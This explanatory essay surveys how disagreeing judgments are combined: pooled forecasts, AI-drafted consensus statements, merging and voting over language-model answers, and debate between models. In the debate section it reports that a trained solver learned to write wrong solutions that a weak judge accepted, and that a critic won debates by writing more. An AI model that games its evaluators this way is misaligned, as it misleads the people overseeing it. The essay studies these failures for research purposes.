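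New information can make the hedge wrong. An adviser who knows that the miners are in A should tell the rescuers to block A, even though the rescuers' plan was sensible given what they knew. Kolodny and MacFarlane also imagine an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but understands the water better. This adviser knows that leaving both shafts open would seal off A and flood B, saving either everyone or no one, while blocking A would save nine wherever the miners were. Blocking A, which had looked like a gamble, is now the safe option. Combining the surveyors' beliefs about the location therefore isn't enough if both are wrong about the water.

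Parfit describes a rescue in which hedging is right only because the two rescuers cannot communicate. Each must choose A, B or C. They save nine lives if both choose A, ten if both choose B or both choose C, and none if their choices differ. B and C are equally good, so neither person can tell which of them the other would pick. A stands out as the only option that would save nine, so both should choose it. If they could exchange a single word, they could save ten.

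Expected value may also be the wrong standard. Mason suggests that when a risk falls mainly on one person or group, it may be better to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule, we would block neither shaft even if that saved only four miners, because blocking either one might save nobody. People who accept the same probabilities can therefore disagree about hedging if their attitudes to risk differ.

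### When two forecasts justify a third

Pooling beliefs can also justify a probability outside the range of the sources' forecasts. Suppose an event starts with a probability of 50 percent. Two forecasters then see separate pieces of evidence, and each ends up at 70 percent. Each piece of evidence has raised the odds from 1 to 1 to 7 to 3. If the evidence is independent given the outcome, the two effects multiply:

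7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9.

These odds correspond to a probability of 49/58, or about 84 percent. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call such a result synergy. For forecasts p and q, their rule, Upco, gives

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)),

which is the same as extremising the logarithmic pool with a factor of 2.

The philosopher David Christensen gives the example of a doctor who is 97 percent confident in a drug dosage, after allowing for a possible mistake in the calculation. A colleague independently calculates the same dosage and is 96 percent confident in it. A linear average would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5 percent, but learning that someone else got the same answer should raise it above 97 percent. Similarly, if two spectators are each 80 percent sure that the same horse won a race, both should become surer when they compare notes.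 This holds whenever each spectator thinks the other would be more likely to report 80 percent if that horse had won than if it had lost.

Unlike the surveyors, these forecasters would probably accept the combined answer of 84 percent once they understood where it came from. A forecaster who says 70 percent is reporting what one body of evidence supports, and has no reason to insist on that number after learning of more evidence. A test of endorsement that compares the output only with the original forecasts would wrongly count 84 percent as an error.

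Easwaran and colleagues offer the basic rule for people who have completely independent evidence and are equally reliable in responding to it. Without independence, the rule can give a badly wrong answer. Ten independent forecasts of 70 percent would justify a combined forecast of about 99.98 percent, but if all ten forecasters had relied on the same newspaper article, the combined forecast should stay near 70 percent.

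The starting probability matters too. If the event had a probability of 80 percent before either forecaster saw anything, two forecasters who each say 70 percent have both seen evidence against it. Multiplying their odds, then dividing by the starting odds of 4 to 1 to avoid counting them twice, gives 58 percent, which is below both forecasts. Two forecasts of 70 percent can therefore combine to 84, 70 or 58 percent, depending on what the forecasters knew and where they started.

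For opinions about an objective chance, such as the bias of a coin, Upco effectively adds the other person's evidence to one's own. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) discusses this result, which is due to Franz Dietrich. Suppose two people start with no idea of a coin's bias, and each sees seven heads and three tails in separate tosses. Each person's belief about the bias is then a Beta(8, 4) distribution. Multiplying the two distributions and rescaling, as Upco does, gives Beta(15, 7), exactly the belief of someone who saw all 20 tosses. Because the two people already agreed about the coin, combining their evidence mainly makes them more certain of its bias. The probability that the next toss lands heads rises only from 67 to 68 percent.

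### When the sources want different things

Hedging and synergy both assume there is a fact to find out. The surveyors, for example, will eventually learn where the miners were. But two people who want different things may never learn anything that proves one of them wrong, since, as Gilboa and colleagues put it, "tastes cannot be wrong". A compromise between them may still be a good idea, but it can't be a hedge against one of them being mistaken.

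Moral disagreement is harder to classify, because someone can be unsure which moral view is correct. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue for treating this uncertainty much as the rescuers treat theirs. Each moral theory assigns an option a degree of choice-worthiness, which measures how strong the reasons for choosing it are. The person deciding weights these degrees by the probability of each theory and picks the option with the highest total. MacAskill and Ord reject both following the most probable theory and choosing the option most likely to be right. Applied to the miners' two possible locations instead of two moral theories, either rule would lead the rescuers to block a shaft.

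MacAskill and Ord recommend this only "when it is possible to do so", but with values it often isn't. Suppose two residents disagree about how to use a piece of land, and each rates three plans for it from 0 to 10.

| | First resident | Second resident | Total | Total with second resident's ratings doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it wild | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Build a football pitch | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
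| Half of each | 4 | 7 | 11 | 18 |

The compromise wins on the original ratings, and the pitch wins if we double the second resident's. Doubling them changes none of that resident's preferences, even between gambles, so we can't use the residents' preferences alone to decide which total to use. The surveyors didn't have this problem because both were counting lives. One remedy is to give everyone's values the same range, and *Bayesian social aggregation* cites a 2021 theorem that leads to a sum of values rescaled this way. But using equal ranges is a choice about fairness, because it gives equal influence to someone who cares a great deal and someone who barely cares.

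The residents could settle the matter by agreeing on a plan. Each might accept the half-and-half plan as a settlement while rejecting it as an ideal, because the alternative may be years of argument. What people will accept therefore depends on what happens without a deal. Such acceptance is a good reason to carry out a plan but a poor reason to believe a forecast. A statement that the miners are halfway between the shafts would be false even if both surveyors signed it.

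### Asking people whether they accept the result

Language models can draft texts for people to agree on. The best-known system for this is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study with 5,734 participants. Members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a political or social question. A language model drafted possible group statements, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule used the predicted rankings to choose a statement. The members criticised it, and the system wrote a revised version.

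In one experiment, a participant in each group also wrote statements as a human mediator. The other members preferred the machine's statements 56 percent of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Those ratings are evidence against the suspicion that the machine won support by being vague. Members' views also moved closer together during the process.

A 56 percent preference is modest, though, and the mediators were not professionals. People can also prefer one statement to another and accept neither. The system doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on something untrue. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues had tested more directly whether people notice what is missing, using an earlier system. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of a consensus statement, those members were more likely to disagree with it.

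In *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View*, Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish consensus from compromise. If one member of a household wants chicken for dinner, another beef and another lamb, they have a consensus that dinner should include meat. Eating chicken tonight and the others another time is a compromise. The researchers used Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, to write compromises between people with opposite feelings about public places, such as whether a neighbourhood felt safe. In their most elaborate method, they scored how closely each draft matched the feelings in each view, then had the model revise the draft using those scores.

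Fifty people rated the results for acceptability from 1 to 100. For every pair of views, each person saw five options: the opposing view itself, one compromise from a simple prompt, one from a prompt that made the model reason in steps, and two from the method with feedback. The two feedback compromises came first 37 and 40 percent of the time, the step-by-step one 18 percent and the simple one 5 percent. The opposing view never came first. So people preferred some compromises to others, and almost any compromise to accepting the opposing view. But these are rankings, and someone who found all five options unacceptable would still have ranked one first.

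The researchers also selected compromises by how small the gap was between their similarity scores for the two views. A text equally far from both views would score perfectly on this gap measure, even if both people hated it. The team then trained two smaller models to write compromises. They judged the results by the same gap and by word overlap with the earlier compromises, but did not have new raters assess them.

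A bigger weakness is that the raters judged from a viewpoint the researchers assigned them. The researchers did this to keep raters' own opinions out of the results, but it means the study tested what people think someone else would accept. In one example, a resident feels safe because the neighbours are close, and another is afraid of drug users in the local park. The researchers favour having volunteers host evening activities there. They criticise a proposal for motion-activated lights and discreet cameras because it overlooks the first resident's sense of community. Yet that resident's suggestions had included more streetlights, and nobody asked which plan the resident would accept.

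## What is lost when several language-model answers are merged into one?

Bhattacharyya and colleagues wanted text that two people could both accept. Developers more often merge language-model answers hoping for a result more accurate or complete than any single answer. But a written answer contains many claims, and a model that merges several answers can take one claim from each without detecting that the claims depend on different assumptions.

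### One question, three rules

Someone has a 9:00 meeting on the far side of a river and asks a language model which way to drive and when to leave. The software samples five answers. Three assume the bridge is open and recommend leaving at 8:20 for the 40-minute drive across it. The other two assume the bridge is closed for repairs and recommend leaving at 7:30 for the 90-minute drive along the north road.

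Voting counts the final answers and returns the most common one. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this method for language models in 2022 and called it self-consistency. The model reasons to an answer several times, and the software discards the reasoning before counting. Here the bridge at 8:20 wins three to two.

With selection, a judge, usually another language model, reads the five answers and returns one of them unchanged. It can choose the minority's answer if it has information about the repairs, but otherwise it could choose either the majority's answer or the minority's.

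With synthesis, a model reads all five answers and writes a new one. It might write that the bridge could be closed, so the driver should take the north road, leaving at 8:20. The driver would then arrive at 9:50, which is late whether or not the bridge is open. The route and the departure time both come from the original answers, but none of those answers supports combining them.

When voting and selection treat each answer as a whole, they can still return a wrong answer, but they can't return this one, because no sample gave it. Counting votes on each claim separately would bring back the problem of the three judges, whose majority findings contradicted each other.

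For the same reason, voting and selection can't return what may be the best answer, which is to check whether the bridge is open and take the north road at 7:30 if there is no way to find out. A synthesis could recommend that even though no sample did.

### Correct answers that lose the vote

Voting works when answers can match exactly, as numbers and multiple-choice letters can. Two essays almost never match exactly, so software would first have to group them by meaning.

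Even when answers match, the most common one may be wrong. In *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) gave 220 competition mathematics problems to four open-weight models and combined the answers of three models at a time. On average, at least one sample was right in 83.6 percent of cases, but voting chose a right answer in 72.2 percent.

A judge that reads the reasoning could in principle recover the other 11 points. But language-model judges also respond to how often an answer appears and the style it is written in. Lee and colleagues showed each distinct answer only once to hide its frequency, and had a model rewrite all the reasoning in the same plain prose to reduce differences in style. When they tested the rewriting on 12 pairings of a judge with a set of models, the judge's accuracy rose in eight, by up to 5.7 points, and fell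 in three.

They also found a use for the first bias. After a judge had chosen an answer, they asked again, showing its choice once and the strongest rival twice. Judges abandoned 59.8 percent of their wrong choices but only 19.1 percent of their right ones, so a choice that a judge keeps is more likely to be right. Most of this 40.7-point gap doesn't depend on showing the rival twice, since asking the same question again produced a gap of 32.5 points.

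### The selection bottleneck

The best-known method of synthesis is Mixture-of-Agents, which Junlin Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024. Several different models each write an answer. The models in the next layer use those answers to write new ones, and after the last layer a single model writes the output. This method beat individual models on the benchmarks Wang and colleagues used. In 2025, Li and colleagues replied with Self-MoA, which merges several answers from one strong model, and reported that it did better than mixing models. Their results suggest that including weaker models can lower average quality enough to outweigh the benefit of diversity.

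Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that both findings could be right, because the value of a diverse team depends on how well someone can pick out its best answer. Let M be the expected quality of a team's answer picked at random, and O the expected quality of its best answer. If a selector returns one of the answers, the expected quality of the output is

Q = sO + (1 − s)M,

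where s measures the selector's skill. Picking at random gives s = 0, and always picking the best answer gives s = 1.

For example, say the strongest model averages 70 points. A mixed team's answers average only 60, but the best of them averages 80. A selector with s = 0.8 gets 76 points from the team, which beats the strongest model, while one with s = 0.2 gets 64. The team breaks even with the strongest model at

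s = (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5.

The researchers define s as (Q − M)/(O − M), so the formula is true by definition for any selector. But they add two assumptions that could be false. The first is that copies of the same model give answers of nearly equal quality, so a selector gains almost nothing by choosing among them. The second is that synthesis has an s of about 0 or less.

They tested these ideas on 42 tasks, from debugging code to writing fiction, using a team of Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judges compared each method's output with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 0.5 means the method did as well as one call to one model.

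| Method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| A panel of judges selects an answer | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| The three models vote for the best answer | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Claude Sonnet writes a synthesis | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The original judges had also made the selections in the first row, so they were partly grading their own choices. The researchers repeated the grading with three independent judges, but dropped one because it rated 99.6 percent of its comparisons as ties. The remaining two ranked the methods in the same order, but selection's lead over the single answer shrank by almost two-thirds.

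Synthesis lost under both sets of judges, but the experiment doesn't show why. Claude Sonnet wrote the merged answers, which were compared with an answer from Claude Opus, a stronger model. A weaker writer might lose to Opus even when given good drafts. To separate the effect of merging from the effect of using a weaker writer, the study would have needed a condition in which Opus wrote the synthesis or Sonnet answered alone. Maryanskyy and colleagues interpret the result as "synthesis averages, selection picks", but they measured which answers the judges preferred and did not examine the merged texts for blended positions or contradictions.

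The voting result is weak evidence about self-consistency, because these tasks had no short answers to count. Instead, each model voted for the answer it rated best, and a random draw broke ties. The vote therefore selected one answer, with the models that wrote the answers as judges.

Surprisingly, selection's win rate rose to 0.929, or 0.726 with the independent judges, when Claude Haiku, a much weaker model, replaced GPT-5.4 in the team. The researchers suggest that a weak answer makes the best one easier to recognise. However, the swap also gave the team a second Claude model, and Claude Sonnet was one of the original judges. Sonnet's judgments gave selection a win rate of 0.994 for this team, compared with 0.631 from the DeepSeek judge. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and call it exploratory.

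They also had the panel choose from three answers by Claude Opus. The win rate was 0.512, and the independent judges couldn't tell the answers apart. Both results support the assumption about copies of one model. It fails for difficult mathematics, where a model can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

### Right answers from wrong ones

Mathematics is also where synthesis has done best. For example, two solutions might calculate the price of 12 books at 15 dollars each with a 20 percent discount. One correctly multiplies 12 by 15 to get 180 but subtracts 20 dollars instead of 20 percent, arriving at 160. The other miscalculates the product as 170 but applies the discount correctly, arriving at 136. Voting and selection can return only 160 or 136. A synthesis can apply the second solution's 20 percent discount to the first solution's product and get the correct answer of 144. The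 steps fit together because both solutions describe the same order, whereas in the driving example the route and the departure time depended on opposite assumptions about the bridge.

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to do this. They gave it a problem along with eight solutions it had written earlier, and asked it to correct, complete or combine them. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the answer key and 0 otherwise. They called the trained model AggLM. The table gives its score on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with the value of s that each score implies under the definition above.

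| Method | Correct (percent) | Implied s |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 35.7 | 0 |
| Selection by a model trained to score solutions | 40.3 | 0.18 |
| Synthesis without training | 44.9 | 0.36 |
| Majority vote | 45.9 | 0.40 |
| Synthesis with training (AggLM) | 50.0 | 0.56 |
| At least one of the eight solutions is right | 61.4 | 1 |

Here synthesis ranks first and selection by a separate model ranks last, nearly the reverse of the order that Maryanskyy and colleagues found. The range from 35.7 to 61.4 percent also shows how much eight samples from one model can differ. The exam has only 30 problems, but AggLM beat voting on all four contests tested, by about 3 to 5 points.

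Its advantage was largest when the most common answer had few supporters, which is when a correct answer is most likely to be in the minority. When most of the solutions agreed, it did about as well as voting. These results depended on the mix of training examples. Zhao and colleagues called an example hard if the majority answer was wrong and easy if it was right. Training on hard examples alone gave 46.1 percent and including every easy example gave 46.7, both little better than voting. The best mixtures had fewer easy examples than hard ones.

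A model can also merge solutions repeatedly. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, start with 16 solutions to a problem. To write each solution in the next round, the model reads four random solutions from the current round and tries to improve on them. After the last round, the software returns one solution at random. On the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, the method raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8 to 59.3 percent. Because the final solution is picked at random, the whole gain came from the rewriting.

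The solutions become more alike with each round. Venkatraman and colleagues warn that a line of reasoning that appears in several solutions can crowd out the others, so they keep many more solutions than the model reads at once. When a puzzle has one right answer, the solutions should eventually converge. But if a question has two defensible answers, the same process might eliminate one, and a user who saw only the final solution wouldn't know it had existed.

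Other studies find that synthesis usually stays close to its inputs. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), the synthesised answer differed from the majority vote on only 5 to 7 percent of questions. Those departures helped on average, and some were right when every sample was wrong. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites a finding that synthesised answers often just copy one of the inputs, and argues that a model trained only to select can do equally well. Selection is also easier to train, because developers can check all the candidate answers once, in advance, whereas they have to check each new synthesised answer. According to *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026), voting makes no use of the correct steps in a solution whose final answer is wrong, but synthesis is limited by the very long prompt needed to hold many solutions.

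On questions with short answers, synthesis without special training does about as well as voting. Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, tested four small open-weight models on seven benchmarks covering law, science, medicine, stories and logic. Synthesis with Mixture-of-Agents averaged 70.3 percent and majority voting 69.0, though Mixture-of-Agents used twice as much text. It scored about 6 points higher than voting on graduate-level science questions but about 5 points lower on stories that require keeping track of where people think objects are, possibly because seeing one another's answers led the models to the same mistake.

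Zhao and colleagues could train their model because every problem had an answer key. Questions on which informed people disagree have no such key, so a model's success at merging solutions to math problems is weak evidence that it will handle conflicting policy advice well.

### Councils

Several products now offer synthesis to ordinary users, often under the name "council". In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a small web app called LLM Council. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) quotes his description, in which several models answer a question and "review and rank each other's work", and then a "Chairman LLM" writes the final response. It was a weekend project, and VentureBeat reports that Karpathy said he wouldn't support it.

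The AI search company Perplexity offers a similar feature, Model Council, which sends a question to three models and has another model combine their answers. According to CIOL, a technology news site, the combined answer shows where the three agree and where they differ. In the driving example, a user could see that the models disagreed about the bridge.

OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, has a system for merging answers called Fusion. One model lists the points of agreement, contradictions and unique insights in the answers, and the model writing the final answer works from that list. Thomas describes the company's own test of Fusion in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*. The test used DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks with detailed marking checklists. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 58.8 percent alone and GPT-5.5 scored 60.0. When Opus merged an answer from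 each, the result scored 67.6. Merging two answers from Opus itself scored 65.5, so most of the gain didn't require a different model.

This result supports synthesis, but the cause is again uncertain. Each member of a panel could search the web, so a panel of two did more research than a single model, and Thomas suggests that Opus alone would have scored higher if it had been allowed more searches and other tool use. The test also had no condition in which a judge picked the better of the two answers.

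*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks without web access. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each wrote an answer. Grok 4.6 then organised the claims, conflicts and assumptions in those answers into notes, and a separate call to Grok wrote the final answer from the notes without seeing the original answers. Readers can check the notes to see whether a missing detail was lost during the analysis or during the writing.

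The council scored 70.98 on average, well above GPT's 64.81 and Gemini's 62.65, but practically level with Claude's 70.52. It beat Claude on 49 tasks and lost to it on 49. Always choosing the best of the three answers would have given a score of 72.35. By the definition of s above, the council's score implies a value of about 0.78, far above the 0 that Maryanskyy and colleagues assume for synthesis.

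Grok scored only 50.19 when it answered alone, so a synthesis can match the best of its sources even when the model writing it is much weaker than they are. A weaker writer is therefore a less convincing explanation for the poor results of synthesis in the 42-task study. However, the Grok result was scored with a checklist, which favours merged answers because each point covered earns credit, while judges in the 42-task study compared whole answers.

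Wu and colleagues also had Grok merge the three answers in a single step, without notes. This method scored 69.12, nearly two points below the council. But on the 68 tasks where the provider reported the same version of Grok for both methods, the single step scored 1.7 points higher, so the notes may not improve the answer.

The checklists show what each method left out. The next table groups the requirements by how many of the three original answers met them, and gives the percentage of each group that each merged answer met. The last column gives the percentage expected from picking one of the three answers at random.

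| Original answers that met the requirement | Council | Single-step synthesis | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 99.1 | 97.4 | 100 |
| Two | 85.7 | 79.6 | 66.7 |
| One | 51.1 | 43.7 | 33.3 |
| None | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0 |

Both kinds of synthesis lost about half of what only one model had contributed, though they kept more than a random pick would have. They almost never added anything that all three models had missed.

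A smaller test by the writer Rohit Krishnan, *LLM councils show groupthink* (2026), gave a worse result for synthesis. Krishnan gave three models 16 open-ended prompts, half strategy problems and half writing tasks. Claude Sonnet split the answers into separate ideas, and two judges marked the good ones without knowing which model had produced them or whether they had made it into the final answer. When a fourth model blended the answers, it kept 22 percent of the good ideas that only one model had suggested. A council with peer review, like Karpathy's, kept 24 percent, and a selector that returned one answer whole kept about 37 percent.

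Picking one of three answers at random would keep a third of such ideas on average, so the selector did only slightly better than chance, and both kinds of blending did worse. One of the lost ideas, from a plan for recovering damaged customer data, was to ask customers to confirm doubtful details, such as their address, the next time they logged in. Krishnan notes that the blended answers usually read better, so someone who saw only the final text would have little reason to suspect anything was missing.

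The exact percentages are doubtful. The selector kept only 24 percent of the good ideas that several models shared, but an idea found in at least two of three answers should appear in a randomly picked answer at least two-thirds of the time. Either there were too few shared ideas to measure this, as Krishnan partly concedes, or the matching method missed many that were there.

Peer review favoured shared ideas, keeping about a third of them. Krishnan compares this to 1980s research by Stasser and Titus, who found that human groups tend to discuss information that several members already have and neglect what only one of them knows. Parulekar and colleagues point out that language models are more likely to have invented a claim when their samples disagree about it. Keeping only what the models agree on will therefore remove some errors along with the unusual insights.

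Wu and colleagues traced two answers through their council's notes to see how the council handled conflicts. One task concerned New Zealand's market for structural steel, and the models gave incompatible figures for the size of building projects. The notes for the writer included the instruction "Do not combine into a false average without stating methods." They also flagged one model's table of yearly employment as an estimate, and the final answer presented it as a rough range rather than as official data. That answer scored 88.1, while the best of the three originals scored 81.7.

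The other task was about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans. According to the notes, no insurer could be called the best without comparing the policy wordings, which none of the models could look up. The final answer therefore gave conditional advice, and it repeatedly questioned whether a budget of 15,000 euros would be enough. It scored 57.4, lower than all three originals, partly because the checklist gave credit for ranking the insurers and giving a clear verdict on the budget.

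## Does debate between models resolve disagreement or split the difference?

Models in a council usually answer separately, while models in a debate respond to each other. Researchers use "debate" for two very different procedures. In adversarial debate, two models compete to convince a judge, who picks a winner. In cooperative debate, several models read one another's answers and revise their own, usually until they agree. Cooperative debate can average the answers themselves, but adversarial debate selects one side's answer, so averaging can happen only in the judging.

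### A judge who picks a side

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adversarial debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks as the winner the one that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, in which case training models to win would make them honest.

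In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of objecting, she would have lost, because Bob had already offered something better than Alaska. A debater therefore gains nothing by moving towards a middle position once the debate has started.

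A compromise can still win if a debater proposes it at the start and can defend it. A debater can also argue that nobody can settle the question, for example because Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward that argument only when the debater justifies it. Bob could defeat it by naming an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised the solver's peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. However, a judge that picks a side can pick the wrong one, and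 before the researchers limited the length of the critiques, the critic won almost every debate by writing more.

A dishonest debater might also build an argument so long and tangled that an honest opponent can't find the flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits a newer protocol, prover–estimator debate, with progress on this problem. One model breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true.

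### What an average verdict hides

In adversarial debate, averaging happens when several verdicts are combined into one score. Kenton and colleagues ran the judge eight times on each debate and used each debater's share of the votes as its reward. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several human judges, and training a model to predict verdicts because human time is expensive.

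A judge's average confidence over many debates does not show whether the judge reached a verdict in each one. Suppose the judge's confidence in the first debater averages 50 percent over 100 debates. The judge may have been 50 percent confident every time, reaching no verdict, or may have been 100 percent confident in 50 debates and 0 percent confident in the other 50, reaching a clear verdict every time. The variance distinguishes the two cases. With confidence measured from 0 to 1, it is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

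One yes-or-no vote per debate isn't enough to tell whether the judge is voting at random in evenly matched debates or each side is winning half the debates outright, because about half the votes go each way in both cases. Running the judge eight times on each debate would reveal the difference. Outright wins give counts of 8–0 or 0–8 every time, whereas eight independent coin tosses all agree in only 2 of 256 cases, or 0.8 percent. This difference is visible in the vote share for each debate but is lost in an average over all the debates.

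*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known science and technology. Copies of a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the debates. The researchers instructed half of the judges to hold a correct general belief about the topic and the other half to hold a false one.

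Reading the debates pushed judges with correct and false beliefs further apart. Those with the correct belief chose the true statement 91.41 percent of the time before the debates and 93.43 percent after, while those with the false belief fell from 13.13 to 8.08 percent. Their combined accuracy barely changed, from 52.27 to 50.75 percent, which looks like guessing if the two groups aren't separated.

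Other judges did better. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, both groups improved, and overall accuracy rose from 50 to 60 percent. Human judges, who brought their own beliefs, raised their accuracy from 41 to 58 percent. Their accuracy didn't improve when a single adviser argued for one answer instead of a debate.

### Revising towards a shared answer

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known version of cooperative debate. Several copies of a model answer a question separately. Each copy then reads the other answers and writes a new one, and the process repeats. With two rounds of debate, three copies of an early ChatGPT model reached 82 percent accuracy on arithmetic, compared with 67 percent for one copy and 69 percent for a majority vote without discussion. In some cases, the copies reached the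 right answer through discussion even though all of them had started out wrong.

In one of their examples, a copy gave a hybrid answer before reaching the correct one. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first copy correctly counted 595 gems, and the second miscounted the rubies and answered 225. After reading both solutions, the second copy accepted that there were 140 rubies but calculated the emeralds as twice 140, minus 35, for a total of 560 gems. This answer combined the first solution's ruby count with an error left over from the second, whereas averaging the two totals would have given 410. Both copies answered 595 in the next round.

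Du and colleagues found the models quite "agreeable", and telling them to be more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. When the models wrote biographies, they tended to disagree about uncertain facts and leave them out, which removed some errors but also hid the disagreement.

Social scientists have a simple mathematical model of such discussions, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. In each round, every member replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions. If two members start at 0.1 and 0.9 and each gives their own opinion a weight of 0.7, they move to 0.34 and 0.66 after one round and eventually meet at 0.5. No opinion can leave the range of the starting opinions. In a variant, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, members also keep giving some weight to their first opinion, so some disagreement can remain.

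Whether language models follow this rule seems to depend on the model and the set-up. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), the rule fitted the opinions of Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek V3 agents well and those of Mistral Large agents worst. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), agents nearly agreed after discussing bitcoin, but not on the opinion the rule predicted. The rule correctly predicted whether they would end up for, against or neutral 32 percent of the time, no better than guessing. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that some model families move outside the range of their starting opinions, which no weighted average can do.

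### Why the majority usually wins

Questions with a few distinct answers often have no halfway point, so debate tends to favour the most common answer. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, explain this with a mathematical model in which each agent infers the idea behind the answers it reads. The agent multiplies its own probability for each idea by the probability that the idea would produce each of those answers.

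Suppose an agent favours the right idea by 9 to 1, then reads three matching wrong answers. If each answer is three times as likely under the wrong idea as under the right one, the odds shift by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, to 9 to 27, and the agent now favours the wrong idea by 3 to 1. That shift would be sensible if the three answers were independent evidence, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

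Estornell and Liu prove that, as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round of debate changes their favoured idea approaches zero. They also prove that expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. One remedy they propose is to pass on only a varied subset of the answers, so that repeated answers carry less weight.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that discussion by itself doesn't change expected accuracy. In the paper's model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its count. For each answer it reads from the group, the agent adds one to that answer's count.

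Suppose every agent starts with six counts for the right answer and four for wrong ones, so each has a 60 percent chance of being right. On average, three of five answers will be right. An agent that reads all five then has an expected share of

(6 + 3)/(10 + 5) = 0.6

for the right answer, the same as before. A lucky discussion in which all five answers are right raises the share to 11/15, and one in which all five are wrong lowers it to 6/15, but the average doesn't move. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The result holds whenever the average belief of the agents that an agent reads, including itself, equals its own belief.

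Voting, by contrast, improves accuracy straight away. If five agents each have an independent 60 percent chance of being right and there are only two possible answers, their majority is right about 68 percent of the time.

The theorem assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so it leaves out the possibility that a good argument persuades more than a bad one, which is what supporters of debate hope for. The evidence that real models behave similarly comes from seven benchmarks, where the average accuracy of five agents barely changed from round to round. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1 percent, the best debate method 73.8 and a simple vote 76.9. With Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4. When Choi and colleagues instructed agents to keep or adopt the majority's answer, the debates improved, but their average scores were still below the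 simple vote's.

Several forms of debate did beat voting on medical questions, by up to about 2 points, when Choi and colleagues gave the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a much larger gain in teams of five, where accuracy on school mathematics rose from 34 to 62 percent by the third round of discussion. But the gain was about 26.5 points whether an agent had one peer or 29, so it probably didn't come from hearing more opinions. It may have come from the chance to reason before answering, which the agents had only in later rounds because they had to give their first answer before explaining it. The experiment didn't test this explanation by having agents revise their answers alone. On Fermi problems, where there are few steps to check, revision made almost no difference.

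Judges also tend to move toward the majority. Carro and colleagues had panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges discuss their verdicts after a debate. Judges in the minority changed their verdict 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54 percent of minority judges gave in, and accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. Panels did better when they voted without discussion.

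In these panels, minority judges who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong. In panels that mixed different models, the wrong ones gave in more often, and discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58 to 64 percent. The judges in the mixed panels were also assigned personalities, so the difference may not be due to the models alone. Human judges gained nothing from discussing a debate beyond what they had gained from reading it.

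### When the team knows who the expert is

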